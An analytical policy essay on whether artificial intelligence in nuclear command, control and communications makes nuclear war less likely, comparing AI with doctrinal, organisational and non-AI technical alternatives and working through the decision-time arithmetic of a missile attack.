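# The stability benefits claimed for AI in nuclear command, compared with non-AI and doctrinal alternatives

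## Nuclear command, its uses of AI, and the meaning of strategic stability

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass the order to its forces. Computers have done part of this work for decades. The nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals while artificial intelligence (AI) improves quickly, and some are considering how much more of the work AI should do.

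Officials and analysts who favour AI in nuclear command often argue that it will make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders more time, better warning of an attack and surer means of retaliating after one. A state can also pursue each of these ends without AI, for example by buying new sensors or changing its doctrine on when to launch. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, brought 30 specialists together to discuss the subject. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), warns that key assumptions behind the use of AI "remain untested against alternative approaches". Participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for running such a test. Running one requires knowing what nuclear command does, what "AI" refers to and what would count as "stable".

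### What nuclear command has to do

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. In situation monitoring, satellites and radars detect a launch, operators check whether the signal is real, and intelligence staff compare it with what else they know about the adversary. Planning mostly happens long before a crisis, when staffs prepare strike options for a president to choose from, though they may have to adapt the plans as events unfold. Decision-making covers the assessment, the consultation with senior advisers and the choice itself. Force direction means sending the resulting orders, including any order to stop, to submarine, bomber and missile crews in a form they can verify. Force management is the year-round training, maintenance, logistics and deployment of weapons and crews.

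Shanahan (2025), a former head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* between the exercise of the president's authority (NC2) and the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that make it possible (NC3). Participants in the Federation's workshop spoke of more than 200 separate programmes in the American NC3 system, and the US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems. Shanahan adds that many more conventional sensors, networks and weapons feed into these systems or could do so, and nobody has a full map of the connections.

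A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call this "always/never", and the two requirements are in tension. A coded lock makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also adds a step that can fail when a genuine order arrives. Giving launch authority to commanders in the field makes retaliation more certain but misuse easier. New software can also improve one at the expense of the other, so an assessment that covers only gains in speed or reliability is incomplete.

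### Three kinds of software under one name

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of software, and much of the disagreement about what nuclear forces already use comes from this.

In a rule-based system, programmers write the instructions themselves as if/then statements, such as "if a heat source climbs at a certain speed along a certain path, report a missile." The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace any result back to its rule. The system is weak in cases the programmers did not foresee.

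A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from data. Developers might show it many thousands of labelled satellite images and adjust it until it can tell a missile launcher from a lorry. Nobody writes the rule it ends up applying, and often nobody can fully state it. Such systems can find patterns that no programmer would have thought to describe. But their performance can drop when conditions differ from those in the training data, and an adversary can exploit them by making small changes to what the sensors detect or by corrupting the training data.

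Generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, is machine learning that produces text, images or other media. It could summarize intelligence reports or draft a list of military options, but it can also generate fluent statements that are false. Developers increasingly build generative models into agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

Any of these can serve as decision support, meaning software that summarises, assesses or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. Mishra and Reiner (2025), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This favours written rules, whereas the stability benefits that advocates now hope for depend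 mostly on the newer kinds of software, which meet those criteria poorly.

### What is publicly known to be in use

For the United States, the public record looks roughly like this:

| Function | Uses of AI described in public | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Rule-based detection and tracking of missile launches; software that merges data from many sensors | Firm for rule-based software; accounts differ on machine learning |
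| Planning | None confirmed | Workshop participants discussed possible uses and the data they would need |
| Decision-making | None confirmed in formal procedures | US Strategic Command has announced that it will use AI to speed up human decisions |
| Force management | Machine-learning forecasts of equipment failure | Mishra and Reiner list this as an existing use, without naming a fielded nuclear system |
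| Force direction | None confirmed | Officials and analysts have proposed AI for secure communications and for checking identities and signals |

The evidence is best for early warning. Rule-based software identifies a ballistic missile launch and its trajectory from satellite or ground sensors, and human operators validate the result. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado that merges previously separate data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors and lets operators assess threats faster. They class Pathfinder as machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, attributes the merging of early-warning data to "classic", rule-based AI and thinks the United States is only "likely exploring" machine learning in its nuclear forces. It found the public evidence on generative AI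 unclear.

Mishra and Reiner also list computer vision that monitors mobile launchers and submarines, language software that scans diplomatic messages for signs of escalation, and statistical forecasts of an adversary's moves. These passages deserve some caution because they shift between what such tools do, can do and could do, and they name few deployed systems.

Sources disagree more sharply about whether AI has a place in nuclear command at all. The specialists at the Federation's workshop broadly agreed that AI was already part of American nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Both could be right if Shanahan meant only newer, learned systems and the workshop also counted rule-based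 software. Even so, Shanahan's claim about intentions looks too strong. In a 2025 statement to Congress, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture" (quoted by Mishra and Reiner). His successor, Richard Correll, went further in March 2026 and told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll's remark concerns the analysis of large streams of data and does not specify which of the five functions use the results.

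Participants in the Federation's workshop observed that much of the American nuclear command system is too old to support modern AI in operations. They saw this as an opportunity, since designers can still decide where AI belongs before the new hardware limits their choices.

Claims about China rest far more on inference than on knowledge. Two academic experts briefed the workshop, and the discussion focused mostly on motives. China may be enlarging its arsenal because it doubts its forces would survive an attack, and American use of AI to find mobile launchers would deepen that doubt. China might in turn use AI to track the American sensors searching for its launchers, and so hide the launchers better. Participants thought China was moving towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command, but acknowledged that little public information supports this. They also noted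 that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear purposes. None of this establishes that any particular Chinese nuclear system uses machine learning.

Even less is public about Russia. Apart from general policy statements, the best-known fact is that the Soviet Union had Perimeter, a partly automated system from the 1980s for ordering retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. A system that old does not show what Russia does with modern AI.

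### Strategic stability and its parts

The idea that AI might stabilise or destabilise nuclear relations goes back to an argument about fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a shooting, but each may think the other is about to fire, if only from fear of being shot, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. Two nuclear powers can be in this position even when they have no dispute worth a war. Schelling's remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The balance is stable when neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation in a first strike.

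Let *F* be a state's losses in a war that it starts, *S* its losses in a war that the other side starts, and *p* the probability, as its leaders see it, that the other side is about to attack. If the state strikes now, it loses *F*. If it waits, it loses *S* with probability *p*, and nothing if the attack never comes. Striking first therefore gives lower expected losses only when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If *F* is 90 and *S* is 100 on some scale of damage, leaders would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before a first strike made sense, even if they considered only their own state's losses. If going first would cut those losses to 60, they would need to be only more than 60 per cent sure. Real leaders have more than two choices and no such numbers, but the model helps distinguish two terms in the literature. First-strike stability concerns *F*/*S*, and depends on forces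 and on how little either side would gain by striking first instead of second. Crisis stability also takes in *p*, which rises and falls with warnings, rumours, threats and misreadings during a confrontation.

A single measure can push these in opposite directions. Suppose one state uses machine learning to track its rival's mobile missile launchers. In a tense week, its leaders can see that the launchers are still in their garrisons, so their estimate of *p* falls, which improves crisis stability. But the same data would let them destroy the launchers on the ground, so their *F* also falls and first-strike stability worsens. The rival, knowing this, has more reason to fear an attack and may consider firing its missiles before it loses them. Shanahan regards this kind of tracking, of submarines as well as launchers, as an especially destabilising use of AI because it weakens the other side's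 confidence in its ability to retaliate. An evaluator who considered only the tracking state's perspective would record an improvement.

Schelling's successors disagreed about how broadly to define strategic stability. In a joint statement of 1990, the American and Soviet governments tied it to removing the incentives for a nuclear first strike. Others added arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build more weapons. The physicist and policy analyst James Acton distinguished three uses of the term in *Strategic Stability: Contending Interpretations*, a collection the US Army War College published in 2013. The narrowest meant the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, a wider one meant the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the widest meant something close to harmonious relations in general. Some strategists also doubt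 that stability is always desirable. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in the 1960s that a secure nuclear balance might make smaller wars safer to start.

Broad definitions of strategic stability are too loose for judging command technology, since almost anything affects international harmony. Strategic stability is more usefully defined as a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first or to escalate out of fear. Stability in this sense is a property of the relationship between rivals, which officials often overlook. In October 2024, for example, the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture" (quoted in Kimball). An advantage over an adversary can strengthen deterrence but may still leave the adversary more frightened.

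Launch doctrine affects how much a decision to fire depends on warning. Under launch on warning, which US documents often call "launch under attack", a state fires on sensor evidence of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. This keeps its missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it risks a launch in response to a false alarm.

Under a ride-out policy, a state retaliates only after an attack has landed and its commanders have confirmed it. This removes most of the danger of a false alarm, but it requires weapons, leaders and communications that can survive the attack.

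### Official commitments to human control

Governments have so far responded to AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that people will stay in charge, but these promises vary considerably in scope.

In a joint working paper submitted at the United Nations in 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The wording covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. Shanahan points out that the three governments did not mention AI. In 2023 the US State Department included nearly the same sentence in its first draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

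The most often cited commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is not binding, and it is narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers the decision but not what informs it.

The US Congress took a different approach in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. It declared a policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, and it named three areas of concern: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. All three concern the "never" half of always/never. Congress did not list the quality of warning or of the advice a president receives.

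Later American proposals have extended beyond nuclear weapons to military AI more broadly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported in June 2026 that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The House text of that legislation, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was still a bill on 8 December 2026.

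Non-nuclear states have pushed for more at the United Nations. The General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 1 December, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. It also records a concern that AI could shorten "action and response windows", whereas advocates expect AI to lengthen them. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these governments had already promised human control in their own words, so their refusal to support this text, which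 also demands oversight of entire systems and calls for published doctrine, does not show that they reject human control.

The pattern continued in 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount that proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support at the spring review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The news site InDepthNews reported that the final draft omitted this language, which only Russia had opposed in earlier rounds. The conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the collapse chiefly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, so AI does not seem to have been the cause.

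In its national report to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing and for executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Russia's report stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs and called this an immutable constant. Russia's wording is vaguer than the American wording, but it matters because the Federation's workshop had counted only four of the five NPT nuclear powers as having made such a statement. India, which is outside the NPT, told a UN committee in the autumn that only humans should take the final decision on nuclear use, according to a report in the Marathi-language Pudhari News (2026). On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of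 those states had boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

### Why human control leaves the stability question open

A state that honours these commitments will not let software launch nuclear weapons on its own authority, but few serious proposals for AI in nuclear command include that. The disputed uses are in warning, analysis and advice, where a person still decides.

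A person with full control over a decision can still decide badly if the information is wrong. In 1983 there was a human in the loop when Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, and the outcome depended on whether the officer on duty believed the report. Shanahan's main worry is that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information in front of them, and some of that AI may be in conventional intelligence systems that no one thinks of as nuclear. A president could keep full authority and not know that software had shaped the briefing. The 2022 wording and the American promise of 2026 both cover "informing" a decision, but neither specifies what a human has to do at that stage. An analyst who spends an hour checking raw sensor data and one who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's summary are both in the loop. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association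 in Washington, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient, and notes that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would put it into practice.

Stability also depends on what the other side believes, and a promise about internal procedure is hard to verify from outside. Participants in the Federation's workshop feared that states would assume the worst, namely that a rival had connected its early-warning sensors to an automated launch system. Even if everyone believed the promise, it would not solve the launcher-tracking problem, because a force that AI has made easier to find is just as exposed when a human orders the attack.

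A nuclear command system can keep a person in charge whether its owner adds machine learning to the warning chain, buys better radars or stops planning to launch on warning. Requiring human control therefore does not help determine which of these would leave leaders on both sides under less pressure to fire. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists called not only for human control but also for the government to assess, before adopting an AI system, whether a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technical upgrade could bring similar benefits at lower risk.

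## The argument that AI makes nuclear command more stable

American commanders have argued publicly for AI in nuclear command mostly on the grounds of speed and advantage. General Anthony Cotton told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions itself (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). He said that keeping a human in the loop would help "maintain our edge over our adversaries" (Breaking Defense, 2024). He also expected superiority in AI to strengthen deterrence by tying nuclear and conventional forces more closely together (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, 2025). Air Force and Space Force officers on a 2025 panel hoped for faster decisions and quick, secure delivery of orders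 (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*).

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, comes closer to a claim about stability. In a speech covered in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. He wants the military to shape AI so that it strengthens deterrence, leaves judgement to people and "reduces the risks of miscalculation". Fewer miscalculations would mean more stability. But Correll also predicted a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the nation that first fully harnesses AI in fields including command and control, which would give a rival that believed him reason to be afraid.

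### Strong and conditional versions

Sarah Mineiro, an associate of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the boldest version of this argument in the center's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). She argued that AI suits almost every part of nuclear command except automated authority to release weapons. She said the military already uses it to process missile-warning signals, and that it can help staffs plan and rehearse. Her central argument was that an intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the president can spend more of that time thinking if machines classify the signals and work out the flight paths. Mineiro warned the audience that she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate.

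Her opponent was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. He replied that AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and that no data exist for a nuclear war. A system could therefore work well enough in peacetime for its operators to trust it, then fail in a crisis.

Scharre had been more hopeful a year earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk "if properly implemented", by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. Most of the article is about what proper implementation would require. Officials would have to decide how much raw data an analyst must review, whether two independently trained algorithms must agree, and what words appear on the screen. If software detects a crew fuelling a missile, for example, the screen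 could show "fueling", which describes what was detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion that may be wrong.

Messmer (2025) makes a similarly conditional case in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House. She argues that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gives leaders more time. But it could also give a false warning of an attack, and developers would have to train it largely on other kinds of data because so few nuclear crises have occurred.

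Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, focuses more on forecasting than on warning. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines a war in which American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. They consult a model containing profiles of Chinese leaders and estimates of China's aims and forces. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input to their decision. Peters concludes that it is irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

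It is hard to tell whether the model's forecasts are accurate. In this example, the model puts the chance of a nuclear response at 12 per cent. A commander might go ahead at 3 per cent and refuse at 12, but telling a good forecast from a bad one at that level would take many comparable crises, and there have been almost none. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin raises a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), that AI is poorly suited to judging intent because evaluators have no clear truth to check its answers against. A planner who trusted the forecast might also order a strike that uncertainty would otherwise have ruled out.

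### Four premises

To get from any of these statements to the conclusion that a state should adopt AI for the sake of stability, a proponent needs four premises:

1. AI improves some function of nuclear command, such as warning.
2. The improvement survives its passage through the operators who use the software and the leaders they advise.
3. Rivals do not react in ways that cancel it.
4. No available alternative gives the same gain at less risk.

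If the first three are true, AI makes nuclear command more stable than it is now. Only with the fourth does it follow that AI is the right way to make it so. Proponents have defended these premises very unevenly:

| Proponent | AI improves a function | People preserve the gain | Rivals do not cancel it | No alternative does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and Correll | Asserted for warning, analysis and decisions | Rests on the promise that humans will decide | Assumed; both expect an advantage over rivals | Not argued |
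| Mineiro, opening the CSIS debate | Defended with examples of present uses | Assumed: leaders get the time that machines save | Assumed | Assumed |
| Depp and Scharre | Defended as a possibility | Treated as the main condition | Treated as a task for diplomacy | Argued only about automated launch, where they prefer the alternative |
| Messmer | Defended, with doubts about errors and data | Doubted: operators may lack time to challenge the software | Treated as a task for diplomacy | Assumed |
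| Peters | Conditional on AI predicting better than people | Partly addressed: the forecast is one input | Assumed | Compares AI only with human forecasters |

The premise about rivals has the least support relative to its importance. Cotton counted closer integration of nuclear and conventional forces as a benefit. But Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson warned in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' workshop that combining the two command systems could blur the line between nuclear and conventional operations and make inadvertent escalation more likely. An adversary that attacks a communications network to win a conventional battle may also disable part of the nuclear command system.

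Messmer, Depp and Scharre hope that governments can manage such reactions by talking to each other. Lin doubts that they could agree on limits to AI itself. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what a computer is running, and a state could disguise its code even from on-site inspectors. His objection applies more to binding limits than to talks, which could still correct some mistaken beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) theorises that states' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they will take in adopting AI.

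There is even less evidence on how AI compares with the alternatives. Peters asks whether AI forecasts better than people do, but not whether a direct line to Beijing would prevent more mistakes than either. Some American analysts have proposed an automated system to guarantee retaliation. In the clearest comparison with a non-AI measure, Depp and Scharre argue that strengthening US second-strike forces would be safer.

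### The comparator

Whether AI makes nuclear command more stable depends on the comparator, meaning the option it is judged against. Evidence that AI would be more stable than today's system is not evidence that it would be more stable than the best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present American system carries a 10 in 1,000 risk of inadvertent nuclear war over some period, that AI in early warning would cut this to 8, and that a change of launch doctrine would cut it to 5. A careful trial of the AI system would correctly find an improvement, but a government that adopted it on that evidence alone would miss the better option because nobody had tested the change of doctrine.

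Comparing a nuclear command system that uses AI with the current one can mislead evaluators about AI's benefits. Much of the American system is decades old, so a replacement with AI will also have newer computers, communications links and sensors. If warning improves, the cause may be a new radar rather than AI. Evaluators would have to compare the replacement with an equally modern system without AI to find out what AI contributes.

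Making no change is therefore only one alternative to compare with AI, and an awkward one, because equipment ages and adversaries' forces change while a government waits. Another is simpler technology, such as additional sensors, sturdier communication links or rule-based software. Correll himself called data from non-traditional sensors a cost-effective way to make warnings more accurate, in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before he took command (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

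A third class covers organisation and training. The United States already requires confirmation of a missile attack from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radars, and a government could add similar checks or drill its crews more often. A fourth class is changes of doctrine, such as giving up launch on warning. A government can also seek agreements with rivals, which need not concern AI. For example, states can notify each other of missile tests and check the notices against their own sensors.

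These options affect one another's value. Lin argues that nobody can assess AI in nuclear command apart from a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, doctrine, priorities and command arrangements. For example, he says that if the United States retired its silo-based missiles, a false warning would be less dangerous because no one would need to launch them before they were lost. He takes no position on whether to retire them. It follows that a more accurate warning system is worth most to a state that plans to act on warning, and that an assessment of AI that assumes this plan will tend to make AI look more valuable than it would be under another doctrine.

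### The workshop of February 2025

The complaint that nobody has made these comparisons comes chiefly from a workshop the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington on 27 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, co-hosted the workshop and paid for it. The 30 attendees came from Congress, the executive branch, universities, think tanks, funders and the wider national security community. Their unclassified discussions covered definitions, where AI might bring high or unknown risks, how people respond to machines, and China.

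Participants worried least about logistics, predictive maintenance and any output that people have time to check. They worried most about planning, targeting and decision support, where mistakes do more harm and reliable data are scarce. Much of the discussion was about whether AI would give leaders more time to decide. Some participants thought it could and saw this as a benefit. Others feared that a quick machine analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner. The group also noted that states can create decision time in other ways, which may be more or less risky than using AI. This comparison is fairer to AI than critics sometimes are, because most of the alternatives are also untested.

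Participants were also concerned about the software's users. They cited research in which people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to, and they expected human skills to fade as people rely more on the software. Some thought AI might instead correct certain human biases. The group broadly agreed that psychological research is needed on how people react to different ways of presenting information and options, with and without AI analysis.

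The finding that no metrics existed may not hold for classified work. The Federation's summary says there was no process for assessing proposals "at least to the attendees", and because the meeting was unclassified, they could not have discussed a classified process if one existed. The workshop also tested nothing itself. It is still useful evidence because 30 informed people, some of them from government, could not point to an agreed method.

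Besides the comparison of AI with other options, the Federation made four recommendations:

- Those responsible for nuclear command should write guidelines and metrics for judging proposed uses of AI, with a human in the loop.
- The government should turn "meaningful human control" into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keep AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority.
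- Nuclear powers should open channels on the subject, starting with shared terms and confidence-building measures.
- The government should invest in human skills, including training people to think critically about AI under stress.

The recommendation on comparisons does not specify what to measure or who should do the work.

It is uncertain whether any government has since published a method for such comparisons. The policy that Congress adopted in section 1638 contains no metrics. In a separate memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation of American Scientists urged the Pentagon to write a standard framework for the risks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the president issued a memorandum on military AI more generally on 5 June 2026. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update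 its directive on autonomy in weapon systems and told it to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. Those four requirements concern only the AI system itself, so a tool could meet all of them and still improve stability less than another radar would.

### What proponents can reply

The best reply is that a government can buy sensors, train crews and use AI as well, and sometimes one measure makes another useful. Extra sensors, for example, may produce more data than analysts can read, so that they improve warning only when software merges the data. Correll's support for both fits this view. The reply shows that a contest between AI and everything else would be too crude, but it leaves open how much AI adds once the other measures are in place. In the invented example, a new doctrine lowers the risk from 10 to 5. If AI then lowers it to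 4, it removes one unit of risk, compared with the two it would have removed alone. If AI introduces new errors, the combined risk might instead rise to 6. An evaluator would need to test the combination as well as each part. Even when the options are compatible, money and senior officers' attention are limited.

Proponents can also argue that doctrine is politically fixed, so comparing AI with a new launch policy has little practical value. There is good evidence of resistance to changing doctrine. In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll opposed promising never to use nuclear weapons first or lowering the alert level of land-based missiles, and he supported the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. The committee noted that successive reviews of American nuclear policy had also rejected a no-first-use promise. An official choosing among options for next year's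 budget could reasonably set such changes aside.

But none of Correll's three answers settles whether to launch on warning. A president could keep missiles on alert, decline to promise no first use and still wait for confirmed detonations before retaliating. Sensors, procedures and training remain available whatever happens to doctrine. The committee expected the replacement of American nuclear forces to take 20 years, much longer than any administration lasts, so engineers who treat today's doctrine as permanent may build a system suited to a policy that a later president drops.

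The last reply is that modernisation will bring AI into nuclear command anyway. Wolfsthal and Stephenson thought that AI might blend into core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, and Mineiro pointed out that engineers already use AI to design computer chips. If so, a nuclear command system with no AI anywhere may soon be an unrealistic basis for comparison. But the disputed uses, such as assessing an attack or advising a president, would have to be adopted deliberately. Scharre accepted AI in chip design during the debate and still opposed it in nuclear decision-making. The disputed uses also do not appear to be arriving quickly. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations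 and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, for example in cybersecurity.

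## Time to decide

Advocates of AI in nuclear command promise extra time more often than any other benefit. The time that matters is deliberation time, the minutes a leader has to think after detection, assessment and briefing and before an order must go out. Faster software does not automatically add to it, because the gain depends on how the steps between a launch and an order depend on one another and on how people use any minutes saved.

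### From launch to impact

Mineiro's figure of 25 to 30 minutes is the flight time of an intercontinental missile, and the warning time can be shorter. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, depending on the missiles' launch point and path, and at "only minutes" for missiles fired from submarines. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have destroyed the White House in six to eight minutes.

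A state that wants to fire before incoming warheads land has to complete five stages in time. Detection usually begins when an infrared satellite picks up the heat of a missile's engines. Officers then assess the signal by checking whether it is real, looking for confirmation from a second kind of sensor and estimating where the warheads will fall. In the United States they do this in a series of scripted conferences over secure networks. According to Hays, the first sessions deal with the warning data, and a missile attack conference follows if the signs of a launch grow firmer. The third stage is the president's briefing on the attack and the possible responses, and the fourth is deliberation. If the president decides to retaliate, the last stage is transmission and launch. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card, military staff send a short encrypted message, and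 the crews verify it and fire.

The public record is most detailed on this last stage. Bruce Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, said in The New World's *the brain and the bomb* that a crew needs about one minute for its checklist and that 400 warheads could be on their way within five minutes. Much less is public about how long assessment and briefing take. The US government also does not say whether it would launch on warning. Giving up that option would remove most of the deadline, but many proposals for AI assume it will remain, so it is worth examining what AI could add in that case.

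### Three minutes saved in assessment

A rough timetable for a 30-minute flight can start with Blair's five minutes for transmission and launch. In a virtual-reality simulation built by the researchers Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, the president faces a 15-minute countdown. The notes to Riles's interview with Weiner, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, mention seven minutes to decide, which leaves eight for the briefing if it fills the rest of the countdown. Ten minutes remain for detection and assessment, and the split into two for detection and eight for assessment is a guess.

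| Stage | Minutes in the example | What software could speed up | What sets a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | Picking out a missile's heat from the background | The satellite needs a clear view of the engine's flame |
| Assessment | 8 | Combining sensor data and ruling out known faults | A ground radar sees nothing until the missile rises above its horizon |
| Briefing | 8 | Drafting the summary and sorting the options | Someone has to reach the president, speak and answer questions |
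| Deliberation | 7 | Nothing that anyone should want to shorten | The leader's own pace |
| Transmission and launch | 5 | Formatting the message and finding a working link | Identity checks, two-person rules and the crews' checklists |

If AI cut assessment from eight minutes to five and nothing else changed, the president would have ten minutes to think instead of seven. The three minutes gained are 10 per cent of the flight time, but they increase deliberation time by 43 per cent, which is the fairer measure of what a president would notice. Even software that assessed an attack instantly would raise deliberation time only to 15 minutes.

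The full three minutes are also optimistic, because some of the work happens in parallel. In the example, assessment ends ten minutes after launch. If the ground radar first sees the missile at minute nine and commanders insist on confirmation from both satellite and radar, even the fastest software can save only one minute. To gain the other two, they would have to brief the president on satellite data alone. That may be sensible, and Hays thinks a satellite warning might be enough by itself to wake a president. But the extra minutes would come from a looser standard of evidence, which a government could also adopt without AI.

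Reaching the president can cause the same problem. If aides start at the first alert and need six minutes to get the president on a secure line, finishing the assessment in five minutes only means waiting another minute for the president. Speeding up a task saves time only if the task is on the critical path, the slowest chain of dependent steps.

AI helps least when warning time is shortest. With only 15 minutes of warning, the stages other than deliberation, which take 23 minutes in the example, no longer fit. Staff would have to cut more than eight minutes to give the president any time to think, so saving three would not be enough. An attack from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. If Washington has six to eight minutes and the last stage takes five, only one to three minutes remain for detection, assessment, briefing and thought. The missile fields are further inland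 and would have somewhat longer, so the urgent danger in this case is that the president dies before giving an order. Alternative command posts and aircraft from which a president or successor can send orders address that danger directly, while faster analysis does so only if it gets the president out of the building sooner.

### Other ways to gain the same minutes

The example would work the same way if the three minutes came from something other than AI. A government that keeps its launch doctrine can look for those minutes at every stage.

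New sensors can detect an attack earlier or from a better position. In the example, a sensor that confirmed the attack at minute six instead of nine would remove the obstacle that limited the software's gain to one minute. The United States is already moving from a few large warning satellites to many more in several orbits. Hays expects these to give more resilient coverage but points out that much of the new equipment lacks the formal certification nuclear command requires, so officers will have to decide how far to trust it. Arguing about an unfamiliar reading could use up some of the time they gained.

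Rehearsal is a cheaper way to save time. A conference runs faster if the participants have used the equipment before, know who speaks when and have already asked their basic questions. The president's participation matters most, because nobody can answer the president's questions before the president asks them. Practice with the president, and with those who might have to stand in, could take a minute or two off assembling the call and more off the briefing. It would also give leaders some idea beforehand of what the options mean, so they would spend less time learning the vocabulary during the call.

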